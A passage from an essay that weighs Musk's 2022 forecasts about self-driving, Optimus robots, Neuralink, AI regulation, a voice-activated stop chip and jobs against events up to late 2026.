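Tesla's share price can't be used to judge the Optimus forecasts. The shares closed at $386.47 on 21 October 2026, about 440 times annualized third-quarter earnings, whereas established carmakers often trade at around ten times earnings. Investors are clearly paying for something besides the present car business, but the price doesn't show how much of that is Optimus rather than robotaxis, chips or a possible merger with SpaceX.

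Even a share price based wholly on Optimus would only measure what investors expect. If they saw a one-in-ten chance that the robot would be worth $10 trillion, and otherwise nothing, they could reasonably value it at $1 trillion today, even though it would most likely turn out to be worthless. Many investors also take their expectations from Musk, so if a high share price counted as success, he could achieve it just by repeating the forecast convincingly.

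## The remarks on artificial intelligence, its risks and work

Musk's remarks on AI were less specific than his forecasts about cars and robots. We can test against events whether self-driving needs the technology he described, whether Tesla can move that technology from a car to a robot, and eventually whether robots put people out of work. His opinion that AI needs a regulator and his proposal for a safety chip can't be tested this way, but we can check whether he and his companies acted on them.

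### Eyes, brains and cameras

In the clip shown in Vancouver, which CleanTechnica quotes, Musk argued that roads suit drivers who see with eyes and think with brains, so a computer driving on them needs cameras in place of eyes and artificial neural networks in place of a brain. He concluded that the only way to solve self-driving was to solve real-world AI and vision.

The premise about roads is mostly true, since lane markings, signs and brake lights all work by sight. But it doesn't follow that a computer has to drive the way people do. Human drivers show only that eyes and a brain are enough, and a computer with worse judgement than a person might make up for it with better sensors.

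Waymo took that approach. Besides cameras, its robotaxis carry radar and lidar. Lidar measures distance directly by timing the reflections of laser pulses, whereas a camera system has to infer distance from images. Waymo also gives its cars detailed maps of the streets. All this was already working when Musk spoke to Anderson. *Dmitri Dolgov*, a 2020 Lex Fridman Podcast interview with Waymo's technology chief, describes public rides with nobody in the driver's seat.

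Waymo's service was small then. It reached its millionth mile with nobody at the wheel in January 2023, according to *First Million Rider-Only Miles* (Waymo, 2023). The total has since reached 271 million, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026). That is about 135 times Tesla's nearly two million unsupervised miles. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week.

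Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 841 crashes. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found a similar reduction. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco than in Phoenix, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than that of human drivers.

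Waymo still has trouble on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had driven into an active construction closure on US Route 101, and that similar incidents in May had already led to a restriction. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five areas that had them, but kept its city service running. These failures help Musk's case a little, because lidar can measure exactly where a traffic cone stands, but the car also has to recognize that a row of cones means the road is closed, and that takes real-world AI.

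Tesla's defenders reply that Waymo works only in areas it has mapped, and Quartz (2026) notes that analysts raise the same limitation about Waymo's safety data. The point is fair on cost and reach, because Waymo has to prepare each city before serving it, whereas supervised FSD works on most American roads. But Tesla's driverless service is also confined to set zones, and Tesla hasn't yet shown that its approach can work everywhere without a human.

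In a talk in early 2026, Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, defended relying on cameras alone. In the machine transcript, CEO Interviews' *Ashok Elluswamy* (2026), he calls self-driving an AI problem rather than a sensor problem. He said engineers needed other sensors in the 2000s because software couldn't extract enough information from cameras. Tesla's driverless rides show that cameras can be enough on some roads.

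Musk's claim holds if it means only that self-driving needs cameras and neural networks. Waymo uses both, and lidar can't tell a red light from a green one. But few engineers would dispute this weaker claim. The stronger claim, that a self-driving car must rely on cameras alone, is wrong. Waymo had already disproved it on a small scale when Musk gave the interview.

### From a car to a robot on legs

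Musk called a car "a robot on four wheels" and said Tesla could generalize its AI to a robot on legs. Some of the technology has carried over. Fortune (2022) reported that Tesla planned from the start to give Optimus the same FSD computer as its cars. Elluswamy said Tesla now trains its networks on data from cars and robots together.

One of those networks is a simulator. Given some video and an action, such as turning the wheel, it generates the video that the cameras would record next. The driving network takes that video as input and outputs another action, and the cycle repeats. Tesla can use this to replay a real incident in which a car drove too close to a pedestrian and check whether newer software keeps the car further away. Elluswamy showed the same simulator generating indoor scenes for Optimus, including one of a drawer opening.

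Getting a robot to open a drawer is much harder than showing one opening in a video, partly because of the missing sense of touch that Rodney Brooks pointed to. The robot also has far more to control than a car does. Tesla's driving network produces two outputs, roughly the steering and the acceleration, but the early design for Optimus had 40 actuators. If each output had only ten settings, there would be 100 possible combinations for the car and 10⁴⁰ for the robot. In practice, many joints move together, which reduces the difficulty, but controlling the robot is still much harder than steering a car.

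A two-legged robot must also keep balancing even when it stands still, whereas a stopped car stays upright. In December 2025 an Optimus fell over backwards at a Tesla event in Miami after raising its hands to its head, as if a remote operator were taking off a headset. The fall raised doubts about how much the robots do by themselves, according to *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

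Tesla's biggest advantage in driving is its data, most of which doesn't carry over to Optimus. Elluswamy said the cars can produce about 500 years of driving data a day, from which Tesla picks out the rare, interesting moments. If all 10,000 to 20,000 robots planned for the Optimus Academy practised around the clock, they would produce 27 to 55 years of data a day. The car data is also easier to learn from, because a competent human driver has usually shown the right action at each moment. Tesla has had to pay people to demonstrate tasks for Optimus. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Tesla workers were filming themselves doing simple tasks.

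Musk was speaking differently about the robot's difficulty by September 2025, when he was trying to give it human-like dexterity. *Only Starship's Harder* (Sri, 2025) quotes him ranking Optimus second in difficulty only to SpaceX's Starship rocket. The claim that the AI can generalize is **still open**. Tesla has reused its chips, networks and training methods, but the robots in its factories still do specific programmed tasks, so the software from the cars hasn't yet let them do useful things without explicit instructions.

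### Superintelligence and Neuralink

Musk worried most that a superintelligence, an AI much more capable than people, could diverge from what humanity collectively wants. He suggested linking the two more closely. Neuralink, his brain-implant company, might eventually help by giving people a faster connection to computers, since typing and talking are very slow compared with computers. Quartz quotes him admitting that he didn't have "a certain answer to that risk".

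Musk's warning is **still open** because no AI has escaped human control in this sense. But he said only that it could happen, so he wouldn't be wrong even if it never did.

Neuralink has made progress as a medical company. Musk hoped for a first human implant in 2022, according to Coconote's *Elon Musk's TED Talk with Chris Anderson* (2024). Surgeons implanted the device in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, in January 2024. Arbaugh, who is paralysed below the shoulders, used it to move a cursor and play chess by thought. By September 2025, 12 people with severe paralysis had received Neuralink implants. This fits what Musk told Anderson: the company would work on brain and spinal injuries for years before it tried to link healthy people to AI.

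The implants are still too slow to test the larger idea. Neuralink reported in 2024 that Arbaugh had reached 8 bits per second with the cursor. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé et al., 2019) puts ordinary speech at about 39 bits per second. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a healthy person would still communicate faster by talking.

Even a much faster implant might not make AI safer. A person could send instructions and receive answers more quickly, but would still have to judge whether the answers were right, and the implant wouldn't speed that up. A superintelligence that had stopped doing what people wanted could ignore a fast instruction as easily as a slow one. Musk was also talking about the collective will of humanity, but an implant connects only one person, and he didn't explain how implants would combine the wishes of people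 who often disagree.

### The stop command

Musk proposed a simpler safeguard for robots in the home. Teslarati quotes him saying that a robot should have a "localized rom chip" that nobody can update over the air, so that it would stop if anyone said "stop stop stop". The manufacturer fixes the contents of ROM (read-only memory), so a hacker who remotely took over the rest of the robot's software couldn't rewrite the command.

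This is a sensible idea, and factory robots already have emergency stop buttons that don't depend on their ordinary software. Doing this with spoken commands on a walking robot is harder. If the sound reaches the chip through the main computer, a hacker could block it there, so the chip would need its own microphone and its own way of cutting the power. But a robot that loses power while standing may fall on the person who told it to stop, and sitting down safely takes working software. A permanent chip would also be hard to correct. Tesla fixed the faults behind its 2023 FSD recall with an over-the-air update, which Musk wanted to rule out for this chip.

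Tesla does not appear to have published a description of such a chip for Optimus. The company appears cautious about voice commands. Elluswamy said in his talk that it was too early to let people control a Tesla car by speaking to it, because Tesla would first have to protect the system against malicious commands, such as an order to crash. A command that only stops the machine is much safer, but a stranger could still use it to halt someone else's robot.

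### Regulation

Musk's 2022 call for a regulatory agency repeated one he had made on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2019. There he compared the agency to those that oversee cars and aircraft, and complained that governments usually create a regulator only after something terrible has happened.

He has kept supporting some form of oversight since then, while building AI himself. In March 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He incorporated an AI company, xAI, that month, and it released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. Some critics suspected that he wanted a pause so he could catch up.

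His support for California's SB 1047 in August 2024 is better evidence that he meant it. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down. It would probably have covered xAI as well as its rivals. Musk called his support a "tough call" that would upset some people. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

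SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026, is one of the companies covered by the White House's September 2026 AI accord. The company's commitments are voluntary, whereas the agency Musk described to Anderson would have had the power to make companies comply.

### Jobs and abundance

Anderson asked what would happen to workers if an employer could buy a robot for less than a year's wages. Musk said not to worry, because there was already "a massive shortage of labor" and it would continue. *Elon Musk says Tesla's Optimus robots can help* (Barrett, 2022) shows that Musk had been presenting Optimus as an answer to the American labor shortage since January.

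Musk was right about the labor market in the spring of 2022, when the United States had nearly two vacancies for every unemployed person. By late 2025 it had slightly fewer vacancies than unemployed people, but robots had almost nothing to do with the change.

The forecast can't be tested on Optimus yet because there are too few robots and most are not doing ordinary work. If 20,000 robots, the most Tesla plans for the Optimus Academy, each replaced two people, they would replace 40,000 workers in a country with about 160 million, or one in 4,000. Musk expected the early rollout to be "agonizingly slow" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk predicts ‘agonizingly slow’ Cybercab and Optimus rollout*).

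Musk's forecast of a labour shortage also becomes less plausible as robots become more common. A $25,000 robot that worked 4,000 hours a year for five years would cost $1.25 an hour, before electricity and repairs. If it could do most jobs, employers would fill their vacancies with robots, and there would be no shortage. The forecast makes sense while robots are scarce or can do only some kinds of work. Ageing populations could then prolong the shortage for a long time, and people might move into the jobs robots couldn't do. The forecast makes much less sense for the capable household robot that Musk and Anderson were discussing.

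Musk seems to have moved towards that view. At a conference in Paris in May 2024 he said that "in a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job", as Fortune (2024) reported. He may have had a later period in mind than he did in 2022, but he gave no date either time. Predicting both a lasting labour shortage and the end of jobs covers opposite outcomes, so being right about one of them would show little foresight.

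American employment figures for 2026 can't show whether the jobs forecast was right either, because any effect AI has had on jobs so far comes almost entirely from software, not from humanoid robots. The forecast is therefore **still open**.

Musk also forecast abundance, in which goods and services would be available to anyone who wants them. Cheap robots could lower prices greatly, but people who had lost their wages would still need money to buy anything. Musk didn't address that in the factory interview. In November 2023 he told Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, that there would be a "universal high income", according to Fortune (2023). He hasn't explained who would pay it or how. Fortune (2026) quotes his bolder guess that money will eventually "stop being relevant".

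Musk expected automation to start with dangerous, boring and repetitive physical jobs. Language models, which can write text and computer code, are much more relevant to office work. He doesn't seem to have forecast their rise, although he had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and it had released GPT-3 in 2020. TED's chapter list for the factory interview has no entry on them and Coconote's notes don't mention them, though Musk may have made a passing remark that neither includes. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, less than eight months after the interview.
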